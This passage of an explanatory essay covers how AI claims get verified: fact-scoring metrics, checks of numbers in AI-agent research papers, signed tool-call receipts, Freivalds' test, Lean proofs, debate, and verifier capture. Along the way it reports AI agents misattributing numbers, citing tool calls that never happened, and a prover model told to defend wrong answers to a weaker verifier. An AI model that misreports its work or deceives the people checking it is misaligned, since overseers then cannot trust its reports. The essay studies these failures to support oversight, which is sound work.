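A language model then compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Many systems allow only "supported" or "unsupported", so "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims it does not mention. Huang and colleagues use three verdicts: supported, inconclusive and contradictory. The claim about relativity would be contradictory, while a claim about Einstein's favourite street in Ulm would probably be inconclusive.

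They also look beyond the sources an answer cites, because those sources may be wrong and a claim that draws on several documents may have no citation.

FActScore combines the verdicts into the share of claims that have support:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a)

Here y is the answer, A is the list of claims in it, and |A| is the number of claims. The value s(a) is 1 if the chosen source supports claim a and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every claim in A. A system's overall score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers.

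The paragraph scores 6/7, or 86 percent, if the verifier accepts 1922 as the year of Einstein's prize, and 5/7, or 71 percent, if it does not. The splitter affects the score too. If it also produced "Einstein was born", "Einstein won a prize" and "Einstein moved to another country", 5/7 would become 8/10 without any change to the paragraph.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are fairly safe for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but much less safe for disputed medical claims. Weighting all claims equally also means that padding can raise the score. A summary that gave nine correct details about the Munich publisher and then falsely called it a scam would score 90 percent.

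The formula also rewards saying little. The single sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879" scores 100 percent. SAFE's developers therefore used a measure called F1@K, which also rewards an answer for reaching a desired number of supported claims, K. It combines the share of supported claims, P, with R, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

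With K = 10, the short sentence has P = 1 and R = 0.2, and scores 0.33. The full paragraph, with five of seven claims supported, scores 0.59. Someone still has to choose K, and readers do not always want a long answer.

Other scores are not based on a count. In *Veracity* (2025), an open-source fact-checking program by Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, a language model writes a reliability score between 0 and 100 percent and explains it. The program also shows users the sources and their credibility ratings, and recommends sharing claims that score above 60. Curtis and colleagues report no test of whether a score of 70 means a 70 percent chance that the claim is true, though users might read it that way.

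### How well current systems do

In 2023, Min and colleagues found support for 42.5 percent of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for Perplexity. They also automated the judging, and reported that the automated score was within 2 percent of the one from human annotators. Because the score is an average, wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out, so a close match does not show that the software is reliable on any single claim.

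Error rates on individual claims are high. Zheng and colleagues used two collections of labelled answers to measure the share of unsupported claims that each verifier passed as supported. Human annotators labelled the second collection, FaStFact-Bench.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims passed, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | None | 69% | 42% |
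| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Even the best of these pass more than a third of the unsupported claims, partly because language models tend to accept the text they are given. Before training, the small model behind EAVer passed about 89 percent of unsupported claims. Extra training on correct and incorrect verdicts brought another version of EAVer down to 34 percent on the first collection.

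EAVer's own developers made the comparison. The older search-based methods ran on GPT-4.1, and the newer Claude model had no access to search. A current frontier model with a good search tool might do considerably better.

The human labels also deserve some suspicion. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on their own subjects, and secretly included claims whose status was already known. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every one would have produced a higher score.

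The specialists were much better at settling disagreements. When an AI verifier disputed a label, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9 percent. On the resulting collection, Huang and colleagues' verifier was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. That margin may be inflated, because their verifiers also helped to revise the labels.

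### The right number from the wrong place

A claim can fail even though its central fact is real, and software can easily miss this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted fifteen open research problems and ran their own experiments. An AI judge had found integrity failures in 114 of the 135 submissions, but its verdicts did not establish whether the agents had fabricated numbers or misreported real ones.

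The benchmark released the agents' files, so the researchers could check the reported numbers against them. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211 claims, 158 were traceable, meaning the files contained the stated value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 had the wrong source, and six had no source in the available files. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the claims and agreed on 94 percent, though both annotators belonged to the research team.

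The wrong-source numbers are real values that the papers attributed to the wrong thing. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum computing operation, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat.

The obvious automated test is to look for the number anywhere in the agent's files. This test accepted 208 of the 211 claims, including 50 of the 53 untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper, C, with the words that label the same number in a file, E:

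score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score for long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything. To pass, the best match must score at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search, replacing the real number with up to ten slightly different decoys, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than every decoy.

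One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than the decoys, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker correctly did not certify the claim.

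The researchers also tried a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as a verifier. They gave it the labelling instructions, the relevant passage and the three best matches from the files.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted, out of 158 | Untraceable claims accepted, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Language model | About 150 | 19 |
| Strict checker | 78 | 7 |

The language model accepted 95% of the traceable claims. All 19 claims it wrongly accepted were numbers from the wrong source. The strict checker made far fewer of these mistakes, but it failed to certify about half of the traceable claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both, with the checker certifying what it can and the language model sorting the rest for human review.

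### What "certified" is worth

About 89 percent of the claims the language model accepted were traceable, as were 92 percent of those the strict checker certified. Printing either figure on a certificate would be a mistake, because both depend on what share of the claims checked were untraceable. The next table applies the study's acceptance rates to 1,000 new claims.

| Untraceable claims in the 1,000 | Method | Traceable claims certified | Untraceable claims certified | Share of certified claims that are untraceable |
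|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Language model | 855 | 36 | 4% |
| 100 | Strict checker | 444 | 13 | 3% |
| 500 | Language model | 475 | 179 | 27% |
| 500 | Strict checker | 247 | 66 | 21% |

With 100 untraceable claims, a reader who trusts the language model's certificates will be wrong about one time in 25. With 500, that reader will be wrong more than one time in four, although the verifier is as good as before. A certificate can therefore become much less reliable just because the AI systems under test get worse, or because people start submitting claims they expect to fail.

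These numbers are rough. The researchers deliberately included extra claims that the strict checker had certified, so its acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary paper. After correcting for this, they estimate that the checker certifies about 35 percent of traceable claims rather than 49 percent.

An untraceable claim may still be true, because an agent may have calculated a number correctly and never saved it, or quoted it from earlier research. A missing certificate is even weaker evidence against a claim. The strict checker left 126 of the 211 claims uncertified, and 80 of those were traceable, so anyone who assumed that uncertified claims were untraceable would have been wrong about most of them. Tracing a number also doesn't show that the claim is true, since the experiment behind it may have been badly designed.

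### What a verdict finally rests on

Every verifier described so far takes something for granted. FActScore trusts Wikipedia, and the strict checker trusts the agents' result files. Yin calls this the anchor of a verdict and grades verifiers by the kind of anchor they have:

| Level | Anchor | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or text | The answer matches the rules |
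| L2 | Independent facts, such as a measurement or a known answer | The claims checked are correct |
| L3 | A formal method that can fully settle one property | Nothing is missing, as far as that property goes |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing within that domain |
| L5 | A method that would settle every property | No such method can exist |

The important step is from L2 to L3. One of Yin's mathematics problems had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but could not reveal that 0 was missing. Ordinary fact-checking has the same limitation. Every claim in an answer about a medicine can be correct while the answer leaves out the side effect that matters to the reader.

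Yin argues that fact-checking can never get beyond L2, because nobody has a complete formal description of the world to check an answer against. Formal proof can go further for mathematical claims, if someone has stated the right theorem.

An L2 anchor must also be independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to go wrong for the same reasons as the system under test. Yin therefore rules out other language models and places them at L0, however confident they sound. Search-based verifiers are a mixed case, because the web pages come from outside but a language model interprets them. A blanket rule against language models seems too strict, because two models may share many errors or only a few, and one can measure how many.

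The levels do not measure how often a verifier is right, and the grading is tentative. Yin graded 11 of the 17 papers in the survey from their abstracts alone. When AI raters applied the scheme without seeing Yin's grades, they agreed with Yin only moderately (a kappa of 0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Asking what evidence a verdict is based on is useful even without the grades. For the claim about relativity, a reader can trace a web page to an encyclopedia, and the encyclopedia to the Nobel committee's own announcement. No further source is needed because the committee decides what its prizes are for, but few claims can be traced to a source with that kind of authority.

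### Signed records of tool calls

Software can record evidence for some claims while an AI agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to search their email, and it reports, "You have three emails from Alice about the deadline." The user cannot see whether the agent ran the search or what the search returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the program running the agent keep a signed receipt for every tool call, such as this search.

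The language model requests the search, but the surrounding program runs it and records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the sender. The program also stores hashes of the request and the output, which are short codes that change if the content changes. It then signs this record, or receipt, with a secret key that the language model has no access to. If the agent later cites a search that never happened, no valid receipt will exist. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software can flag the difference.

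In the published format, the signature covers the hash of the output but not the separate field for the number of results. A careful verifier would therefore recount the results from the stored output instead of trusting that field.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 91 percent of the errors, including 94.2 percent of invented tool calls, 87.6 percent of wrong counts and 78.4 percent of invented sources. It raised false alarms in 4 percent of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Real agents may make subtler mistakes than the planted ones.

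A receipt shows what the tool returned, which may be wrong. If the email search missed a message, the receipt will record the incomplete result. Receipts also do little about a misleading paraphrase or bad reasoning from good data. "Alice seems worried" may be a poor reading of three real emails, and the software can at most label it as an inference.

Receipts work best for claims that repeat something a tool returned, such as a count, a price or an experimental result. For the AI-written research papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having agents insert numbers directly from their result files instead of retyping them. The researchers expect this to remove most of the misattributions they found.

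## Checking a claim by proof or by argument

Receipts and retrieved evidence are not much help with a long chain of reasoning, where one bad step can be hard to find. An alternative is to require the AI system to supply something that a much weaker verifier can check.

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s under the name of interactive proofs. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply it to a person questioning a language model. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks for details, checks them, and accepts or rejects. A good procedure has two properties:

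- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will probably accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier will probably not accept it, whatever the prover does.

Soundness is a demanding requirement because a sound procedure must limit the chance of error even when the prover is trying to cheat. The error rates of fact-checking software don't provide such a limit. They are averages over a set of test claims, and a system that had learned the software's weak spots could fool it far more often.

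### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) takes a lot of arithmetic. If an AI system claims that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B, a verifier can use Freivalds' test, from 1977, to check the claim without multiplying A by B.

In a small example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the last number as 51. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a random list t of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by t and then A by the result, which gives A(Bt), and compares this with Ct. If C is correct, the two always match. Here they match for two of the four possible lists:

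| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A wrong product of any size passes at most half the time. Let D = AB − C, so that C passes only if every entry of Dt is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say D_jk in row j and column k. Entry j of Dt equals D_jk × t_k plus an amount that depends only on the other coin tosses. Changing t_k from 0 to 1 changes this entry by D_jk, so whatever the other tosses are, at least one of the two values of t_k makes the entry nonzero and exposes the error.

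Each new set of tosses halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 checks the chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 checks take about 60 million.

The verifier needs no information about the system that produced C, but the system must commit to C before it receives the results of the coin tosses. If the system could predict that the verifier would use only (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass the check.

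Most claims are harder to check by sampling. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Ten sessions produce a list of 100 requirements, such as that two sessions in the same room do not overlap. If the schedule breaks one of them, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on it. Assuming the organiser does 90 percent of checks correctly, more than 300 random checks would have to pass to guarantee at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad schedule, so it would be simpler to go through the whole list once.

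Human mistakes also limit how many checks are worth doing. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.55. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but each one also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. In one example, Zhang and colleagues want to accept at most 5 percent of false matrix products and at least 90 percent of true ones. Only five checks guarantee both targets, since four are too few to guarantee the first and six are too many to guarantee the second. They assumed the reliability figures behind this result, and no human verifiers took part in the study.

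### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define "even". A whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The theorem is then that if m = 2a and n = 2b, there is a whole number c with m + n = 2c. The proof sets c = a + b and uses the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

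A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how long it took to find. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem holds unless the kernel has a bug or the proof relies on a false assumption. Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on.

Checking proofs matters more now that AI systems write them faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, according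 to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI acknowledged that results without them might contain errors. The same article reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more.

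Without a formal proof, even the developer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that experts rejected one it had previously been confident about.

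Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still have to read the theorem to check that it is the one they intended. Suppose someone mistakenly defines "even" as n = 4k. Lean will accept a proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the theorem is now about multiples of four. A theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 can be proved with any conclusion, because there are no such numbers. Mistakes are easy to see in these examples, but much harder to see in research mathematics, where one statement may depend on hundreds of definitions.

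According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments for ten results OpenAI released in August and wrote the Lean versions. This doesn't weaken the kernel's check of the steps, but the model could have translated a hard problem into an easier one and proved that instead. Someone who knows the original problem therefore has to compare it with the Lean statement.

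Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting. Scientific American reported that one result by Astra, the model behind the August release, was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that the group did not endorse the proofs. The group stressed that people still have to understand them.

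### Prover–verifier games and debate

Few arguments outside mathematics can be written in Lean, so researchers have tried to train AI systems to make arguments in ordinary language that a weaker judge can follow.

In a prover–verifier game, the prover offers a solution, then the verifier judges it. Training rewards the verifier when its verdict matches the known answer, and the prover when the verifier accepts its solution. The prover may therefore learn to mislead, so the verifier has to improve along with it. Zhang and colleagues cite work on such games by Anil and others from 2022, and a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and others in which this kind of training made it easier for people with little time to check solutions.

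In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two provers argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded only if the judge picks its answer, so it has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. If one debater claimed that the conference schedule had no conflicts, its opponent could search all 100 requirements and report that a speaker had a keynote until 10:30 and a panel from 10:15. The judge would only have to compare 10:30 with 10:15. This works if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can settle the debaters' final point of disagreement.

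The early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and all found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In the study by Michael and others, human judges often made mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Like these judges, most chatbot users question one model, with no opponent to point out what it leaves out.

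In 2020, Saunders and others broke arguments into steps and showed each judge only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

More recent work proves mathematically that a few human judgments are enough to catch a dishonest debater in some forms of debate. But the proofs use human judgment to define what is correct, so they offer no protection if the people are wrong.

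### Two models questioning each other

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried a simpler arrangement that requires no training. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. A second model, the verifier, which is usually smaller, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. The prover responds to each challenge and may change its answer. If the verifier accepts an answer that the prover has never changed, the system reports it with high confidence. If 12 turns pass without a verdict, the attempt counts as rejected.

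They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 harder questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Test | Prover and verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | 63% |
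| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97% | 91% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

On the science questions, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. On HLE, the answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than the others, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. A user who saw only the verdicts would not have known that, on HLE, acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

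It also isn't clear that the questioning was worthwhile. When Sonnet answered each science question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right. That is better than the 84 percent with Haiku as verifier, but it took eight model calls instead of about three. The Haiku figure is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report that 93.5 percent of accepted answers were right for the same pair on the same questions, with only 55 percent accepted.

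Sedoc and colleagues assumed an honest prover. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by giving Sonnet the right answer to each science question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the wrong answer in 6 percent of cases, and in 9 percent when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, though the difference could be chance. Haiku did worse with Sonnet's honest mistakes, accepting seven of 47 (15 percent). One likely reason is that honest mistakes are concentrated on the hardest questions, where the verifier is also weakest.

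We can infer little from these figures about what a more skilful liar could do. Freivalds' test limits the chance of error for every possible wrong matrix, but Haiku chose its own questions, and nobody can calculate the chance that they would expose a given falsehood.

### What text alone cannot show

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (March 2026) argue that no verifier that sees only a model's text can detect certain falsehoods. They focus on "epistemic honesty," which they define as giving the correct answer when there is one and abstaining when there isn't. This is closer to truthfulness than to saying what one believes.

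Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. In one world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. A system whose answer depends only on the question must give each response with the same probability in both worlds. To be epistemically honest with an error rate of at most ε, it has to state the study's conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 if ε is below 0.5, so no such system can do both.

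A system that can look things up could in principle treat the two worlds differently, but it would have to learn to. Mason and Anand's second theorem assumes a supervisor who sees only the text and has limited resources for checking each answer. If checking the Yamamoto answer takes more than that, the supervisor has to give it the same reward whether or not the study exists, so the system cannot learn from the reward when to abstain. Adding judges who read only the same text doesn't help, because they have no new information about Dr. Yamamoto.

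The theorem depends on how much work checking takes, as well as on the text. A claimed matrix product is also just text, but a supervisor can feasibly run 20 Freivalds checks on it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a judge who goes back to outside sources, if the search takes little enough work.

The theorems have limited scope. The first assumes that the system's answers do not depend on which world it is in, but a real model is trained on documents from its world, which may include Dr. Yamamoto's study. The second concerns the reward for one uncheckable answer. Training on answers that the supervisor *can* check might still teach a system to abstain, if the effect carries over to uncheckable ones. Mason and Anand had a computer check their formal results, and they acknowledge that the substantive question is whether their definitions fit real systems. Lean proofs have the same limitation.

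Mason and Anand propose giving the supervisor a measure of the model's uncertainty along with its text. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the spread of these probabilities shows how uncertain it was. They tested this on four fairly small models with 200 questions, half of which had no answer. With no checking, 75.8 percent of the responses were acceptable. When the supervisor could check 30 percent of them, this rose to 90.2 percent if it chose the responses where the model was most uncertain, and to 87.6 percent if it chose by length.

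That is a small advantage, and the signal can be misleading. The models were more certain when they invented citations than when they gave real ones. The company that runs a model also decides whether anyone else can see these probabilities, so outsiders may have to rely on the company to check.

### Who can rerun the check

People can check a Lean proof from OpenAI without trusting the company. OpenAI has not released the model and, according to International Business Times, did not publish the prompts it used, but anyone with a computer can download the Lean file and run the kernel to see whether the proof passes. Doubters can also repeat Freivalds' test with new coin tosses. Taking control of the official verifier would achieve little, because other people could do the check without it.

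Most empirical and political claims have no check like this. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees, along with claims whose evidence is unavailable. No proof could establish whether the Munich publisher had dealings with a dubious company, and no set of random questions has a known chance of exposing a hidden connection. A second court could rehear the case, but it would have to decide whether to believe the same sworn statements, and if it disagreed with the first court, no one could show which was right.

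Some political claims have a part that anyone can recalculate. Suppose a minister says that unemployment has fallen by a tenth since the election. Two people who agree on a definition of unemployment, a set of figures and a starting month will calculate the same change. People may still disagree about whether the definition should include those who have given up looking for work, or whether to trust the agency that collected the figures. A verifier that rates the claim "true" settles these questions for everyone who relies on it, and repeating its arithmetic will not show whether it settled them well.

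## How a verifier can become an arbiter of truth

When a verifier rates a minister's claim about unemployment "true", readers can still look up the figures, ignore the rating or consult someone else. The verifier becomes an arbiter of truth once readers can no longer do any of these in practice. This can happen without anyone planning it, through what Evans and colleagues call "an accidental ossification of the notion of truth", in which mistakes become hard to correct because later judgments build on them.

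### From a wrong verdict to an authority

Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and many specialists didn't believe them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. Ten years later, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in medicine.

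Suppose that chatbots and a verifier had existed in 1983, and one chatbot said bacteria cause most ulcers. The verifier's evaluators would have read the textbooks, asked some specialists and put the probability at perhaps 5 percent. That would have been an honest and reasonable mistake, and it would have done little harm if the verdict had only appeared on a website.

A verifier's mistake does more harm when something depends on its verdict. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects the claim that bacteria can cause ulcers, and hospitals buy only chatbots it has certified. A developer whose chatbot keeps making that claim could lose customers, so it has a strong reason to drop the claim.

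The developer therefore trains the system on the verifier's past verdicts. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that if the training answers contain no mistakes, telling the truth and saying what the questioner believes score equally well, and nobody can predict which habit the system will acquire. The mistaken ulcer verdict favors saying what the evaluators believe, because a truthful system loses a point on it.

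The verdict then becomes a precedent. The evaluators have thousands of claims to check, so they won't reopen the ulcer question each time. When a chatbot says that antibiotics are useless against ulcers, the evaluators look up the earlier verdict and approve the claim. Software trained on their verdicts also approves it, and does so faster. Hospitals use certified chatbots to write patient leaflets, and other programs find those leaflets when they search for evidence. The original mistake now seems to have dozens of sources.

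By this stage, fewer people are likely to object. A medical student who asks what causes ulcers hears that stress and acid do, and so does a grant committee member deciding whether to fund Marshall's idea. Marshall can still publish, but he will struggle to find money, collaborators and readers. The people who run the verifier may even take the lack of complaints as a sign that their verdicts are good.

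Control of the verifier has also become valuable. Acid-reducing drugs were among the best-selling medicines of the 1980s, and patients kept taking them because ulcers tended to come back. A manufacturer would gain much by influencing a verifier that determined what every chatbot told ulcer patients. A manufacturer that succeeded could obtain more wrong verdicts, which would also become precedents.

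The real story went better because, although medical opinion was wrong and changed slowly, journals could publish the new theory and other laboratories could repeat the work. Any verifier will sometimes make the initial mistake. Most of the danger comes from the later steps, which make the mistake harder to notice and more profitable to keep.

### Incompetence, ossification, politicisation and capture

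Evans and colleagues distinguish four ways a truthfulness standard can go wrong. The ulcer verdict began as a mild kind of incompetence, because the evaluators made a mistake that nobody wanted them to make. Such mistakes shouldn't consistently help one side of a political dispute, and more expertise or better methods should reduce them.

Even a correct verdict can ossify, meaning that it stays the same when the facts change. Rules can ossify too, such as a rule that evaluators should rely on standard textbooks. Evans and colleagues see a real possibility that the core of the first AI truthfulness standards will persist for decades, much as constitutions do. Ossified rules are the more serious problem, because a successful appeal about ulcers can leave in place the textbook rule that will produce the next mistake.

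A verifier is politicised when people treat its verdicts as wins and losses for their side. Evaluators come under pressure, and governments start to care how they vote. This can distort the verdicts even if each one is defensible. Suppose one politician says there were no guns at a protest, another says vaccinated people cannot spread a disease, and both statements have exceptions. Evaluators might take the first literally and call it false, but take the second as a loose way of saying "rarely" and call it an exaggeration. Each rating is reasonable alone, so only someone who compares the two will see the bias. Evaluators also have discretion over which politicians to check.

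A verifier is captured when one party gets the verdicts it wants. That party could be a government, but in the ulcer example it would be a drug company. Capture may be quieter than politicisation, where several sides fight over the verifier and all complain. A drug company needs only a few verdicts, and it would prefer the evaluators to do excellent work on everything else, because their good reputation makes those verdicts more valuable.

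One failure can also cause or prolong another. A run of incompetent verdicts gives politicians an excuse to take over the verifier. If a captured verifier ossifies, its verdicts can stand long after its captors have lost power.

### How long mistakes last

A toy model shows why the amount of dissent matters so much for ossification. Suppose a verifier has issued 1,000 wrong verdicts, and that open dissent gets a share c of the remaining ones corrected each year. After t years, the number still standing is

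1,000 × (1 − c)^t

If c is 20 percent, 107 wrong verdicts (about 11 percent) remain after ten years. If c is 2 percent, 817 (about 82 percent) remain. Half the wrong verdicts are gone after roughly three years at the higher rate and after 34 years at the lower one.

A working verifier also makes new mistakes. If it makes e mistakes each year and people get a fraction c of the uncorrected ones fixed, the number left uncorrected approaches e/c. Suppose two verifiers start with no mistakes. The careless one makes 100 a year, but its critics get 20 percent of the uncorrected ones fixed each year. The careful one makes only 50 a year, but people trust it so much that they get just 2 percent fixed.

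| Year | Mistakes standing, careless verifier | Mistakes standing, careful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 336 | 240 |
| 10 | 446 | 457 |
| 20 | 494 | 831 |
| 50 | 500 | 1,590 |
| Long run | 500 | 2,500 |

The careful verifier has fewer uncorrected mistakes for the first nine years, more from the tenth year on, and eventually five times as many. Anyone who tested the two verifiers on new claims would prefer the careful one every time, because such a test measures e but not c. The careful verifier could make only ten mistakes a year if it were to do as well as the other in the long run with so little dissent.

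Precedent makes the difference larger. Suppose every 100 standing mistakes lead to five more each year because evaluators and software rely on them. The careless verifier's total still levels off, at 100/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 667 mistakes. The careful verifier's total grows indefinitely because it corrects 2 percent of its mistakes each year while precedent adds 5 percent. It would keep growing even if the evaluators made no fresh mistakes.

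All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real verifier. The model also assumes that dissenters are right. In practice many are wrong, and a verifier that gives in too easily will replace true verdicts with false ones. Some mistakes are also harder to find than others, and because people correct the obvious ones first, those that last tend to be ones hardly anyone can recognise.

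### Mill's argument

The best-known argument for protecting dissent is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that if an authority silences a true opinion, people lose the chance to give up a mistake. If the opinion is false, people no longer have to defend the truth against it, so they understand the truth less clearly and hold it as a "dead dogma". Most often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth, and people need the unpopular opinion to supply what the accepted one leaves out.

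The authority will reply that it silences only what is false. Mill answers that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". By assuming infallibility he means deciding a question *for other people* without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of the answer. He adds that whole ages are as fallible as individuals, since every age has held opinions that later ages found false or absurd.

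Mill then considers a good objection, that governments constantly have to act on fallible judgment, as when they levy taxes or go to war, so they should also be allowed to suppress opinions they have good reason to think false and harmful. He answers that people are entitled to act on a belief because others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. An authority that forbids refutation removes its own grounds for confidence. Mill says people could not be as sure even of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. He evidently chose Newton as an extreme case, and half a century later Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

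The best evidence that a verifier's verdict is right is that capable people have tried to overturn it and failed. If developers, researchers and users stop trying, the reason to believe the verdict gets weaker even though the verdict hasn't changed.

### When the rules apply only to machines

Evans and colleagues propose standards only for AI systems, so people would remain free to say what they like. This answers part of Mill's argument. Even if a chatbot were not allowed to assert the bacterial theory of ulcers, Marshall could still assert it, and anyone could still refute the accepted view.

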